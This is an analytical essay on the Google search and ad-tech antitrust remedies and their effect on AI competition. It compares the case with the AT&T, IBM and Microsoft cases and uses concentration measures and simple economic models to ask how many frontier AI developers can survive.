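At the 2023 search trial, held when ChatGPT was almost a year old, no witness testified that chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing focused on AI, and Judge Mehta wrote that AI had "changed the course of this case". He said the hearing had been as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to AI as about reviving competition in search.

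AI first affected the scope of the order. Google argued that the court could not regulate chatbots because they were not part of the market it had monopolized. Mehta disagreed, citing the Microsoft case, in which the judge had extended the remedy to server software that was not at issue in the trial. That software could do a similar job to Netscape and Java and could weaken Windows. Mehta applied the same reasoning to chatbots because they, like search engines, answer a broad range of questions. He also relied on testimony from Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Cue doubted that any established search company could seriously challenge Google, and thought companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity were more likely to do so.

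AI only partly explains Google's mild punishment. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) attributes the outcome to the judge's belief that AI already threatened Google's business, and the California Lawyers Association also sees a clear influence on which remedies he accepted. AI does partly explain why he let Google keep paying for default placement. But his reasons for refusing to order the sale of Chrome, which would have been the breakup, did not depend on AI. He cited the legal standard, the poor fit with Google's offence and the practical difficulty of separating the browser.

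His findings on AI were also mixed. He described a fiercely competitive field, with new entrants such as xAI and DeepSeek, plentiful capital, and no model holding a lasting lead. Yet he found that AI had "not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics" in search, where Google still had no true competitor. Google's AI summaries may even have strengthened its position, because they raised its American search queries by 1.5 to 2 percent. So he imposed lighter remedies on Google partly because of competition in search that he expected but did not yet see. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* notes that AI's influence on the decision seemed to be based on the technology of the time, which has advanced a lot since.

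OpenAI and its competitors grew large before the court had done anything for them, and their growth then gave the judge a reason to be more lenient with Google. This is the reverse of the usual story, in which an antitrust case against a dominant company makes room for its successors.

### What the order does for AI companies

Mehta set out his decisions in September 2025 and left the two sides to agree on the wording. They couldn't, so on 5 December he settled their disagreements in a *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), along with a final judgment. The judgment runs for six years and combines limits on Google's contracts with access remedies.

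The contract rules treat the Gemini app like Google Search and Chrome, and Google may not sign an exclusive deal for any of them. It may not require phone makers to carry Gemini in order to get its app store. It also may not stop partners from offering a competing search engine, browser or AI product. Its distribution contracts must end after one year so that rivals can bid again.

Google tried to win looser terms for AI with a draft that would have let it refuse to license Google Maps to phone makers that didn't also take Gemini. Its lawyers said that Google had no market power in chatbots and that Microsoft tied its Copilot assistant to other products. Mehta called the drafting "a semantic head fake". He had seen no evidence about Microsoft beyond the lawyers' statement, and he wrote that the remedies existed to let others compete, not to keep Google level with them. Google did win some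 limits. The rules cover only AI products that mainly answer questions on a wide variety of topics, which leaves out the AI features in Gmail or Google Photos.

The data-sharing rules matter more to AI companies because of grounding, in which a chatbot looks up web pages and bases its answer on them. Without grounding, a model can draw only on its training data. Grounding requires a search index, a catalogue of web pages, and a good one is hard to build. Nick Turley, an OpenAI executive, testified that the company wanted its own index to answer 80 percent of queries. The other 20 percent are rare questions whose answers are on obscure pages, and finding those pages takes years of data on what people search for and click on. Google had declined OpenAI's request for a partnership to ground its answers, although it supplied the same kind of service to Meta.

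The government wanted Google to give competitors a list of the pages in its index, with each page's address and measurements such as its popularity and when Google last visited it. It also wanted Google to share data on advertisements and on what users search for and click. Mehta ordered Google to share some index and user data but no advertising data, and limited that data to protect Google's ranking technology. Google must also sell its search results and search advertisements to competitors, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own.

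Only "qualified competitors" can get any of this. They must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security, and show that they plan to invest and compete. The government decides who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee. Its draft required these companies to compete in search, but Mehta added the words "or with" so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, which compete with search engines but don't run one, could qualify. Google also won a rule that competitors must requalify every year, because a company might collect the data and then abandon its plans. Mehta named OpenAI among the firms that should have no trouble requalifying.

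Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, argued that sharing would discourage Google from improving its product, because competitors would get some of the benefit, and would let them copy instead of invent. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, replied that competitors would still have to offer something different to attract users, and that Google would have to keep up with them. Mehta mostly agreed with her, partly because he thought competition in AI would force Google to keep investing anyway.

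How much the data will help is uncertain. One study that Mehta discusses estimated that Google's data would raise the share of Bing users who click on a result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent on desktop, and shift the market by only about one percent. Smaller search engines should gain more because they start with less data. The order offers OpenAI access it had asked for and could not buy, which Turley said would help it build its index faster. But the data will mainly help a chatbot answer questions about the web. It won't supply the chips, researchers or money needed to train a frontier model.

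### Why Google kept Chrome and its default payments

About a fifth of American searches go through Chrome, where Google is the default search engine. The government wanted Google to sell the browser immediately, and Android too if competition had not improved after five years. Mehta applied the stricter test of causation from the 2001 Microsoft ruling. He found that Google's contracts had contributed a great deal to its dominance, but so had its search quality, investment and brand, and he could not call that dominance "sufficiently attributable" to the illegal conduct.

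He also had practical objections. Google broke the law through its contracts with other companies, not by owning a browser. More than 80 percent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, while the case concerned only the American market. Chrome also depends on Google's computers and engineers for security, sign-in and data storage, so a buyer might get a much worse product. Even the government's expert estimated that a sale would move only about 7 percent of the market to competitors.

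Whether to ban the payments was a closer question. Google paid its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Mehta agreed that a ban might open the market, and might even lead Apple to build a search engine, but he refused to impose one for two main reasons. First, it might hurt partners and consumers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing the money could put it out of business, and phone companies warned of higher prices and fewer features. Second, Google might keep most of its traffic and save tens of billions of dollars, because partners would probably choose it even without payment.

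Mehta also wrote that allowing the payments had become more acceptable since the end of the trial, because AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He said he would reconsider banning the payments if competition did not recover. He refused to make Google report its AI investments to the government, which had earlier proposed and then dropped a forced sale of Google's stake in Anthropic.

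The payments matter for AI because Google can make them for Gemini too. The order bars Google from buying exclusivity but lets it pay a phone maker to install Gemini and place it prominently, and its search profits give it plenty of money to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enough money to bid against Google, which Neeva could not do. Smaller AI companies may find it harder to compete for placement than the order suggests.

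### Google's defence and its critics

Google argues that it won by being better. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's appeal as saying, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Some of the testimony supports this. Cue said that Apple had to choose what was best for its customers, and "today, that is still Google". Mehta reasoned that quality and exclusivity reinforced each other, because the default deals brought Google searches that its competitors never saw, and Google used those searches to improve its results.

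Google said it had already removed the offending terms from its contracts and that further restrictions would handicap it in a highly competitive AI market. It proposed a three-year remedies order. Several commentators approved of how much Mehta refused to order. The Washington Examiner's *Judge's Google antitrust ruling singes but doesn't burn search giant* quotes NetChoice, a technology industry group, praising him for stopping the government from dismantling a leading American company. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) finds the remedy mostly well matched to the offence and agrees he was right not to order a breakup, but objects to inconsistencies in how he ended the unlawful agreements.

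Critics think the judge left the main offence in place. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* argues that the remedies will not meaningfully address the payments at the centre of the case. Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, makes the same complaint in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026). He says that Apple, Samsung and Verizon would manage without Google's money, and doubts that AI has made Google's search monopoly as precarious as the judge thought.

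The critics have the better argument about search. Mehta wrote that the payments left in place the forces that made the market resistant to change, and that Google's improved contracts alone would not restore competition. But a ban on the payments could not have changed who launched the first successful chatbot, because it would have come nearly three years after the launch.

### The advertising case

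The second lawsuit concerned the tools used to sell advertising space on other companies' websites. Google owns an exchange, AdX, where advertisers bid for space, and a program, DFP, that publishers use to manage the space they sell. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had used publishers' need for AdX to force them to take DFP as well. Vaheesan notes that she repeatedly called this "coercive".

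The government asked her to make Google sell parts of this business. She refused, in an opinion that became public on 16 September 2026, and instead ordered Google to change its conduct. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department praised her order for opening up Google's advertising technology but may still appeal her refusal.

Supporters of Google had expected this. A year earlier, *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that Mehta's strict reading of the law made breakups of Google's advertising business or of Meta unlikely, even if the government won on the merits. Google's opponents still have other legal options. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers are opposing Google's attempt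 to pause their trial over its advertising tools while it appeals.

The advertising case has little to do with who leads AI. Brinkema's ruling concerned display advertisements, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic depended on when they built their first models. The case is connected to AI mainly through publishers, who earn money from those advertisements and whose articles AI models use.

### Publishers and AI answers

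When Google answers a question with an AI summary, fewer people click through to the websites it draws on. Google lets publishers opt out of having their articles used to train its main models and to ground answers in the Gemini app. But publishers can keep their work out of the AI summaries on Google's search page only by leaving its search index, and most depend on search for readers.

The government asked Mehta to let publishers refuse each use separately. He accepted that they faced a hard choice but rejected the request, because no publisher had testified and the case concerned Google's deals with phone makers and browsers, not websites. He also declined to ban exclusive content deals, because nobody had shown that Google had signed any. Publishers have since pursued the complaint elsewhere. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over the summaries in September 2025, and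 the European Commission opened an investigation that December.

This dispute could affect AI companies in a way the default contracts did not. Other AI developers have to license publishers' work or risk being sued or blocked, while Google can get much of it through its position in search. If publishers could refuse Google without disappearing from search, Google would lose an AI advantage that comes directly from its search monopoly.

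### The appeals

Both sides have appealed in the search case and jointly asked for argument as early as 9 December 2026. Google wants the verdict overturned. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to keep the verdict but reverse the decision letting Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that the states want the same, warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

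Meanwhile the two sides are arguing in the trial court over how to carry out the order. According to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*, Google says the government and the states are demanding unreasonable measures that go beyond what the court intended. Similar difficulties delayed Microsoft's protocol licences by years, and the order's six-year term is short given how much detail the parties have to negotiate.

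The appeals could change what AI companies receive. If Google wins outright, it will no longer have to share its data or limit its Gemini contracts. If the government wins a ban on Google's payments to Apple and the phone makers, those companies will have to find that income elsewhere, and OpenAI would be an obvious company to ask.

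## What the four cases predict about the leaders of 2026

The appeals will decide what Google owes its competitors, but the lead in AI has already changed. In December 2026, Google shares it with OpenAI, which was a small research company when the government sued Google in 2020, and Anthropic, which did not yet exist. A forecaster in 2020 could have studied the cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft, so we can check how much that would have helped.

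### The cases side by side

AT&T has two rows because its two suits ended in such different remedies.

| Incumbent and case | Outcome and remedy | Platform shift | Successor | Ways with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1949–1956 | Settlement; free patents (access) and a ban on other businesses (conduct) | Transistor, 1947, two years before the suit | None in telephones; new chip makers gained | The remedy; restraint, from the 1952 transistor licences |
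| AT&T, 1974–1984 | Settlement; breakup (structural) | Mobile phones and the internet, mostly after the breakup | No single company | The remedy |
| IBM, 1969–1982 | Government dropped the case; no remedy | Personal computer, mid-1970s, during the case | Microsoft and Intel | Avoiding a remedy, by pricing software separately; some restraint |
| Microsoft, 1998–2011 | Verdict, then a consent decree (conduct and access) | Web, about 1994, before the suit; modern smartphones, 2007, under the decree | Google, and Apple in phones | Restraint; distrust among partners, more weakly |
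| Google, 2020 to now | Two verdicts; conduct and access remedies; appeals pending in search | Chatbots, 2022, two years into the case | None so far; OpenAI and Anthropic share the lead | Restraint, in looser contracts from 2025 |

Harsher remedies did not lead to larger declines. IBM faced no remedy and never regained its place at the centre of computing. Microsoft obeyed its decree for more than eight years and recovered. The government broke up AT&T, and no single company took its place. If court orders decided who led next, we would expect the opposite pattern.

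A case can also matter in less formal ways, but the evidence for these is uneven. It is strongest for IBM's software prices, because the people who set them explained their reasons. The idea that lawsuits distract managers rests largely on one remark by Bill Gates, and nobody has measured the effect on investors or on employees who might leave to start companies.

Only the Microsoft complaint concerned a new platform, while the other suits were about products that had already made the defendant rich. Newcomers used technology that the incumbent had invented in two cases, AT&T's transistor and Google's transformer. The personal computer originated outside IBM, and the web browser outside Microsoft.

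Moschella, a fellow at ITIF, which receives money from Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, concludes from this record that new technology, rather than large interventions, weakens dominant companies. The only interventions he credits are narrower ones, such as the rules that made AT&T connect other companies' telephones. He also blames the 1984 breakup for the decline of Bell Labs and of Lucent, the company that Western Electric became. But Lucent collapsed after 2000, and a lot happened in between. Like the claim that the IBM case created Microsoft, this one assumes that an earlier event caused a later one.

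### Who leads in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and their order depends on the test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. The research group Epoch AI publishes its own capabilities index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be worth paying for, including chip design, finance and law. Arena, a website, shows people answers from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), cautions that these votes reflect taste more than ability.

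| Measure | First | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) second, Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) third |
| Epoch AI index, late November | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tied at about 174 | Every other company's models lower |
| GDPx, 26 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) much improved but "overrated" |
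| Arena votes, 16–22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google also second and third; Meta's Muse Wonder fourth; Claude Fable 5.2 seventh |

The first row comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the tied scores come from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. High scores don't mean that the models can replace staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

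The order also changes quickly. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among AI companies, behind Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. On 27 October, on a revised index, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's best model was eight points behind the leader. Google was first the next day (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) put Google ahead on both the index and the Arena votes in early November, and found that OpenAI's models did better on standardized tests than with voters. By 17 November, Google was third on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's own index for about a year after March 2023, and that no model since has led it for much longer than three months.

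Meta and SpaceXAI trail the three leaders, though not on every test. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked an earlier Kimi third among all models, only three points behind the best.

Moonshot is one of several Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the revised October index, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 32. Epoch AI finds that American companies have made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. A Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4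 months behind* puts the current delay for open-weight models near the bottom of that range. Both estimates put the followers months behind, whereas Microsoft launched its first search engine of its own years after Google's.

Well-informed observers disagree about who is in the race. On 26 November Parekh called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google. Parekh relied mainly on model scores, revenue and valuations. Pejic thinks OpenAI will struggle to raise money, because in the third quarter it took in $10 billion to Anthropic's $17 billion and had operating losses 24 times as large. He may be right, but his prediction is about financing, and OpenAI's models were at or near the top of three of the four measures when he made it.

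### What the leaders owe to people, chips and money

Both newcomers had early leaders who had worked at Google. Ilya Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worked at Google before he joined OpenAI in 2016. Both men left Google at least four years before the government sued it, so the suit cannot have encouraged them to leave.

Older technology companies paid for much of what followed. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Google and Amazon bought stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. All three backers have been antitrust defendants, Amazon since 2023. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing and OpenAI about $750 billion. *Anthropic IPO后AI赛道变双雄争霸* (中财网, a Chinese financial site, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly rents computing power from cloud companies, while OpenAI strains its finances more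 by buying chips and servers directly. Anthropic can now also raise money from the public, and its stock market debut in November, together with a private sale of shares, brought in $107 billion.

The restraint effect may have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic independent, although this was not the subject of the complaint against Google. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind outright in 2014, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google took only minority stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Regulators would probably have examined a full purchase closely, which may have discouraged the giants from trying. But a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders had left one company to run their own, which could also explain why neither was bought. No published document shows a giant dropping a bid for either company because of antitrust, so its role here remains a conjecture.

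Google depends less on outsiders than its two rivals do. It designs its own chips and owns the cloud service, the models, and the phones and search pages through which people reach them. Pejic thinks this will let it put ever more money into better models. Google's position resembles that of AT&T, which also owned its laboratory, its factory and its customers' lines, except that Google sells some of its inputs to its rivals.

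Pejic goes further and says that model quality often rises linearly with cash. Epoch AI's estimates suggest a looser relationship. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about seven and a half times as much computation to train as OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, yet scored 147 on Epoch's index to GPT-5's 150. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5's score with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's computation, but came out in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5. Epoch marks its computation figures for the two American models as speculative, and a three-point difference in scores is within the margin of error. Still, the comparison suggests that money gets a company into the leading group without determining its rank there, and that a company with much less money can follow months behind.

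Every developer also depends on suppliers that a case against Google or Microsoft doesn't cover. Akimitsu (2026) shows in *Artificial Intelligence* that chip packaging and the machines that print advanced chips are far more concentrated than AI models.

### A forecast from October 2020

When the government sued Google, the boldest prediction for the next few years based only on antitrust history would have been that Google would lose its place, as IBM and Microsoft had. So far it hasn't. According to Judge Mehta, Google still has no true competitor in search. It is also one of the three leaders in AI.

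Six years may be too short to judge. In January 1975, six years after the government sued IBM, almost nobody owned a personal computer. In May 2004, six years after it sued Microsoft, more than nine in ten web users still used Microsoft's browser. The prediction would have looked wrong on either date. The date matters for Google too. The prediction seemed to be coming true in early September 2026, when Google ranked seventh, but not eight weeks later.

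A more modest prediction, that a company the government had not sued would join the lead, has come true twice. This is weak evidence that lawsuits matter, because the prediction was easy to make without antitrust history. Evans was sceptical about the influence of the Microsoft case, but in January 2020 he still thought it unwise to assume that Google and Facebook would carry their dominance into the next generation of technology, since IBM and Microsoft had each had only about 20 years at the centre of the industry. Google took the lead in search in the early 2000s, so a run of the same length would have ended in the mid-2020s, about when the AI companies caught up.

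No version of the prediction would have named OpenAI or Anthropic. The Google complaint was about search, so readers would have thought of Bing or DuckDuckGo as likely to gain from it, much as readers of the Microsoft complaint thought of Netscape. AI researchers already knew OpenAI well, but nothing in the history of IBM or AT&T suggested that it would become a leader.

In the computing cases, each newcomer began by working with the incumbent or building on its technology. Microsoft sold IBM an operating system, most people reached Google through Microsoft's browser, and OpenAI used Google's transformer. This is only a weak clue to the leaders of 2026, because thousands of companies use a giant's products. The clue would also apply equally if there had been no antitrust cases.

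### Companies outside the story

Accounts of succession usually stop at IBM, Microsoft and Google, and including other companies makes the pattern less tidy. Of these others, Intel best supports the theory, because the government for once worried about the right market and protected the company that went on to lead it. According to Massarotto, the FTC's 2009 complaint accused Intel of protecting its monopoly in the main processors of personal computers and of trying to gain another in graphics processors, the chips on which most companies now train AI models. In the settlement, Intel changed its patent and licensing agreements with three competitors, one of them Nvidia. It also promised to keep open, for at least six years, the connection that graphics processors need to work in an Intel-based computer. Intel later lost its lead, and Nvidia became the most important supplier of AI chips.

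It is less clear that Nvidia needed the protection. In 2007, two years before the complaint, it released CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. Intel shelved its own planned graphics processor the month the FTC sued, because development was running late. Without a competing product, Intel had less reason to cripple Nvidia's, although it could still have done so to protect its processors. Moschella grants that legal pressure from several governments made the processor market more competitive, but he attributes Intel's decline mainly to phones built on designs from the British company Arm, to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and to AI.

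Alibaba's experience looks rather like Google's. China's market regulator fined it 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, in April 2021 for pressing merchants to sell only on its shopping sites. It has remained one of the country's main AI developers. In Epoch AI's figures for the first half of 2026, its Qwen3.7-Max scored slightly above the best models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but the difference was within the margin of error. In November's Arena votes, Alibaba's best model was four places behind Moonshot's. So a fined giant and several start-ups share the lead in China. The fine was only part of a wider government campaign against technology companies, so its own effect is impossible to isolate.

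The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025, when a judge ruled that it had not proved Meta still held a monopoly, largely because of competition from TikTok. Meta kept its lead in social networking but fell behind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in AI. It was spending heavily on AI and giving its models away during those years, which weakens the restraint-effect argument that the lawsuit made it cautious.

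Nokia, BlackBerry and Yahoo all lost their leading positions without facing a comparable antitrust case. Yahoo's decline is the closest parallel to IBM's, because Yahoo hired Google to supply its search results in 2000 and so gave its successor an audience.

Governments pursued AT&T, IBM, Microsoft, Intel, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and the first four, or 57 percent, lost their positions. Among companies that governments left alone, Nokia, BlackBerry and Yahoo fell while Wu's two examples, General Motors and Boeing, did not, so 60 percent fell. Alibaba's label is debatable. If it counts as displaced because younger rivals such as Pinduoduo have taken so much of its shopping business, the first rate rises to 71 percent and the comparison reverses. The sample is also limited to companies that people mention in this argument.

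### How little three cases can show

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much we can learn from the famous cases. Suppose that a dominant technology company has a 0.6 probability of losing its place within about 20 years if nobody sues it. One theory is that a lawsuit raises that probability to 0.8, and the other is that a lawsuit has no effect. Someone who has no idea which theory is right would start by giving each a probability of 0.5.

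Each time a company loses its place after a lawsuit, the odds that lawsuits matter rise by a factor of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. AT&T, IBM and Microsoft all did so, which gives

(0.8/0.6)³ ≈ 2.4.

The odds are now 2.4 to 1, a probability of about 70 percent. That is some evidence, but much less than three out of three seems to provide.

If Google counts as a company that was sued and kept its place, the odds fall by half, to about 1.2 to 1, because that outcome had a probability of 0.2 under the first theory and 0.4 under the second. The probability that lawsuits matter falls to 54 percent, hardly more than at the start. One exception cancels most of the evidence from the three successes because exceptions should be rare if the first theory is right.

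The result depends on how Google and AT&T are counted, and reasonable people could count them differently. Only six of the 20 years have passed for Google. If half of all displacements happen within the first six years, the chance that Google would still be in place by now is 0.6 on the first theory and 0.7 on the second, and the odds fall only to about 2 to 1. But AT&T arguably doesn't belong in the count, because a court order broke it up and no newcomer overtook it. Without AT&T, and with Google counted as a full exception, the odds are about 0.9 to 1, slightly against the idea that lawsuits matter.

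With these probabilities, it would take 11 displacements in a row to move the odds from even to more than 20 to 1. The three counted here span about half a century, from the 1949 suit against AT&T to Microsoft's loss of the web, so evidence that strong is many years away.

The result depends most on the probabilities assumed. If dominant companies that nobody sued lost their places only 20 percent of the time, each displacement after a lawsuit would multiply the odds in favor of Wu's argument by four. The odds would be 64 to 1 after the first three cases and 16 to 1 after Google. The argument is therefore stronger the less often leaders fall on their own. The falls of Nokia, BlackBerry and Yahoo make a figure as low as 20 percent hard to believe for consumer technology, but the right figure can't be estimated from them because people remember them for having fallen. Finding it would require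 listing the dominant technology companies of, say, 1990 or 2000 without regard to what happened next, and then following each one.

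## What enforcement would do to the number of frontier developers

Past antitrust cases are a poor guide to which company will lead next. They may be a better guide to how many companies can keep developing frontier AI, because that depends partly on things antitrust agencies can change, such as the price of computing power, the supply of investors and the rules for buying smaller companies. An order could add a frontier developer by making computing power or investment easier to get, or remove one by driving investors away. In November 2024 the US government proposed an order that Anthropic said would weaken it against larger rivals.

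### How concentrated the field is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share of a market. A market with one company scores 100², or 10,000. A market with four equal companies scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal companies that would produce it. Since 2023, American merger guidelines have treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

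Akimitsu calculated or collected most of the scores below in July 2026. The chatbot score instead uses Google's estimates of daily queries, which Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia included in his remedies opinion. The AI chip score is the square of the leading company's 86 percent share and leaves out all other companies, so it is a minimum.

| What the shares measure | Index | Equivalent number of equal players |
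|---|---|---|
| Models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models through OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud computing revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chatbot queries, March 2025 | about 5,250 | 2 |
| Models released in early 2026, by country | 5,539 | 2 |
| AI chips, 2025 | at least 7,400 | just over 1 |
| Packaging of AI chips, 2025 | 8,100 | just over 1 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

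The field looks crowded in the first row because that row counts every organization that released one of the 164 models in Epoch AI's sample for 2025. Few of those models can have been among the best of their time. Counted by country, the competition is mainly between two, since Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. The country score for 2026 is provisional because it rests on only 23 models. Only American companies have held the top score on Epoch AI's index since 2023.

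Reasonable measures of usage can differ widely depending on whose usage they record. OpenRouter is a service that lets programmers use many companies' models through one account. No company had as much as a fifth of its traffic in July 2026, and Chinese models that anyone can download had about two thirds. But people choose OpenRouter because it makes switching easy, so its traffic probably understates how attached most customers are to one supplier. Its data also excludes people who use the ChatGPT app. In Google's figures for March 2025, which are old for this industry, ChatGPT had about 71 percent of the queries to the six chatbots listed.

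A high concentration score doesn't prove market power either. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, the critic of the Microsoft remedy, who warns that concentration can rise because efficient companies are winning customers. Akimitsu also cites Korinek and Vipra, who argue that economies of scale in computing power, data and talent push the market for large models towards concentration, so a low score doesn't guarantee that the field will stay open. Counting today's companies can't settle either point, because the number that can survive depends on what it costs to compete.

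### A simple model of entry

A textbook model relates the number of companies to their costs. Suppose N identical companies sell the same product, each decides how much to sell, and the price falls linearly as total sales rise. Each company then earns M/(N+1)² before paying a fixed cost F, where M is the size of the market. For a frontier developer, F is mainly the cost of training a model. Companies keep entering as long as the next one would still cover F.

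Take a market with M = 100. The units don't matter, but they could be billions of dollars.

| Fixed cost F | Companies the market supports | What each earns | What each would earn with one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 3 | 6.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.04 | 1.56 |

The number of companies is √(M/F) − 1, rounded down, where M is the size of the market and F is the fixed cost. Halving the fixed cost from 4 to 2 raises the number of companies from four to six rather than doubling it, because each new company lowers the price they all receive. The fixed cost would have to fall by about 69 percent for the number to reach eight. Doubling the size of the market has the same effect as halving the fixed cost.

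Opening access to inputs can add developers, because F would fall if a court order or a new rule made chips, cloud computing or data cheaper for everyone. Cutting off investors has the opposite effect, because a company that loses its cheapest source of money pays more to finance the same training run. If F rises from 4 to 6.25 for everyone, the market loses a company.

In the economic model, if a court splits one of the four companies in two, each of the resulting five earns 2.78. That doesn't cover the cost of 4 for the next AI model, so one of them eventually drops out or merges. A breakup permanently adds companies only if it also lowers somebody's costs or lets somebody reach new customers. The AT&T breakup gave other equipment makers new customers by letting them sell to the local telephone companies.

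Unlike the companies in the model, real AI companies aren't identical and their products aren't perfect substitutes, so the market may support more of them than the formula allows. They also don't have to cover their costs yet. OpenAI has been running large losses with investors' money, and Google can pay for training out of its profits from search. In practice the number of developers depends on how long investors and parent companies are willing to wait for profits, which the formula doesn't include.

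The fixed cost isn't really fixed, either, because companies choose how much to spend based on what their rivals spend. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that the figure would reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. If chips became cheaper, the leaders might buy more of them, and the cost of keeping up might not fall at all. This is the most serious weakness of the economic model when applied to AI. Cheaper inputs may therefore help followers, who can copy last year's frontier for less, more than they help anyone join the leaders.

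Finally, the model leaves out the misconduct that antitrust law addresses, such as signing exclusive contracts or refusing to supply a rival. It can show what happens when costs change, but not whether a particular company is raising its rivals' costs on purpose.

### The proposal to make Google sell its AI stakes

Godoy (2025) reported in *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment* that Google's minority stake in Anthropic was worth billions of dollars. The government's proposal to make Google sell that stake is the closest thing to a test of whether an antitrust remedy could remove a frontier developer.

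The Department of Justice proposed remedies on 20 November 2024, three months after Mehta ruled against Google. Its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2024) is best known for the proposal that Google sell Chrome, but the remedies would also have barred Google from owning any interest in a search competitor or in a "rival query-based AI product", and given it six months to sell any such interest it held. For ten years, Google would have needed the government's approval to invest in or collaborate with its competitors in search or search advertising.

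The government expected chatbots to become the next rivals to search engines, and it argued that Google's investments could "reduce their incentives to challenge Google". The economic reasoning is sound. If Google owned a tenth of a competitor, it would get back ten cents of every dollar of profit that the competitor took from it, so Google would have slightly less reason to compete. Non-voting shares don't remove that effect, because it comes from sharing in the profits, not control.

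In February 2025, Anthropic objected to the proposal that Google be required to sell its AI investments, and asked to take part in the hearing on remedies. According to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025), Anthropic told the court that Google held non-voting shares in the company, with no board seat and no exclusive rights to Anthropic's products. According to the law firm Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025), Anthropic also argued that a forced sale would lower its market value, make it harder to develop new products, and strengthen much larger competitors, causing the harm the remedy was meant to fix. Godoy reported that the competitors it had in mind were OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

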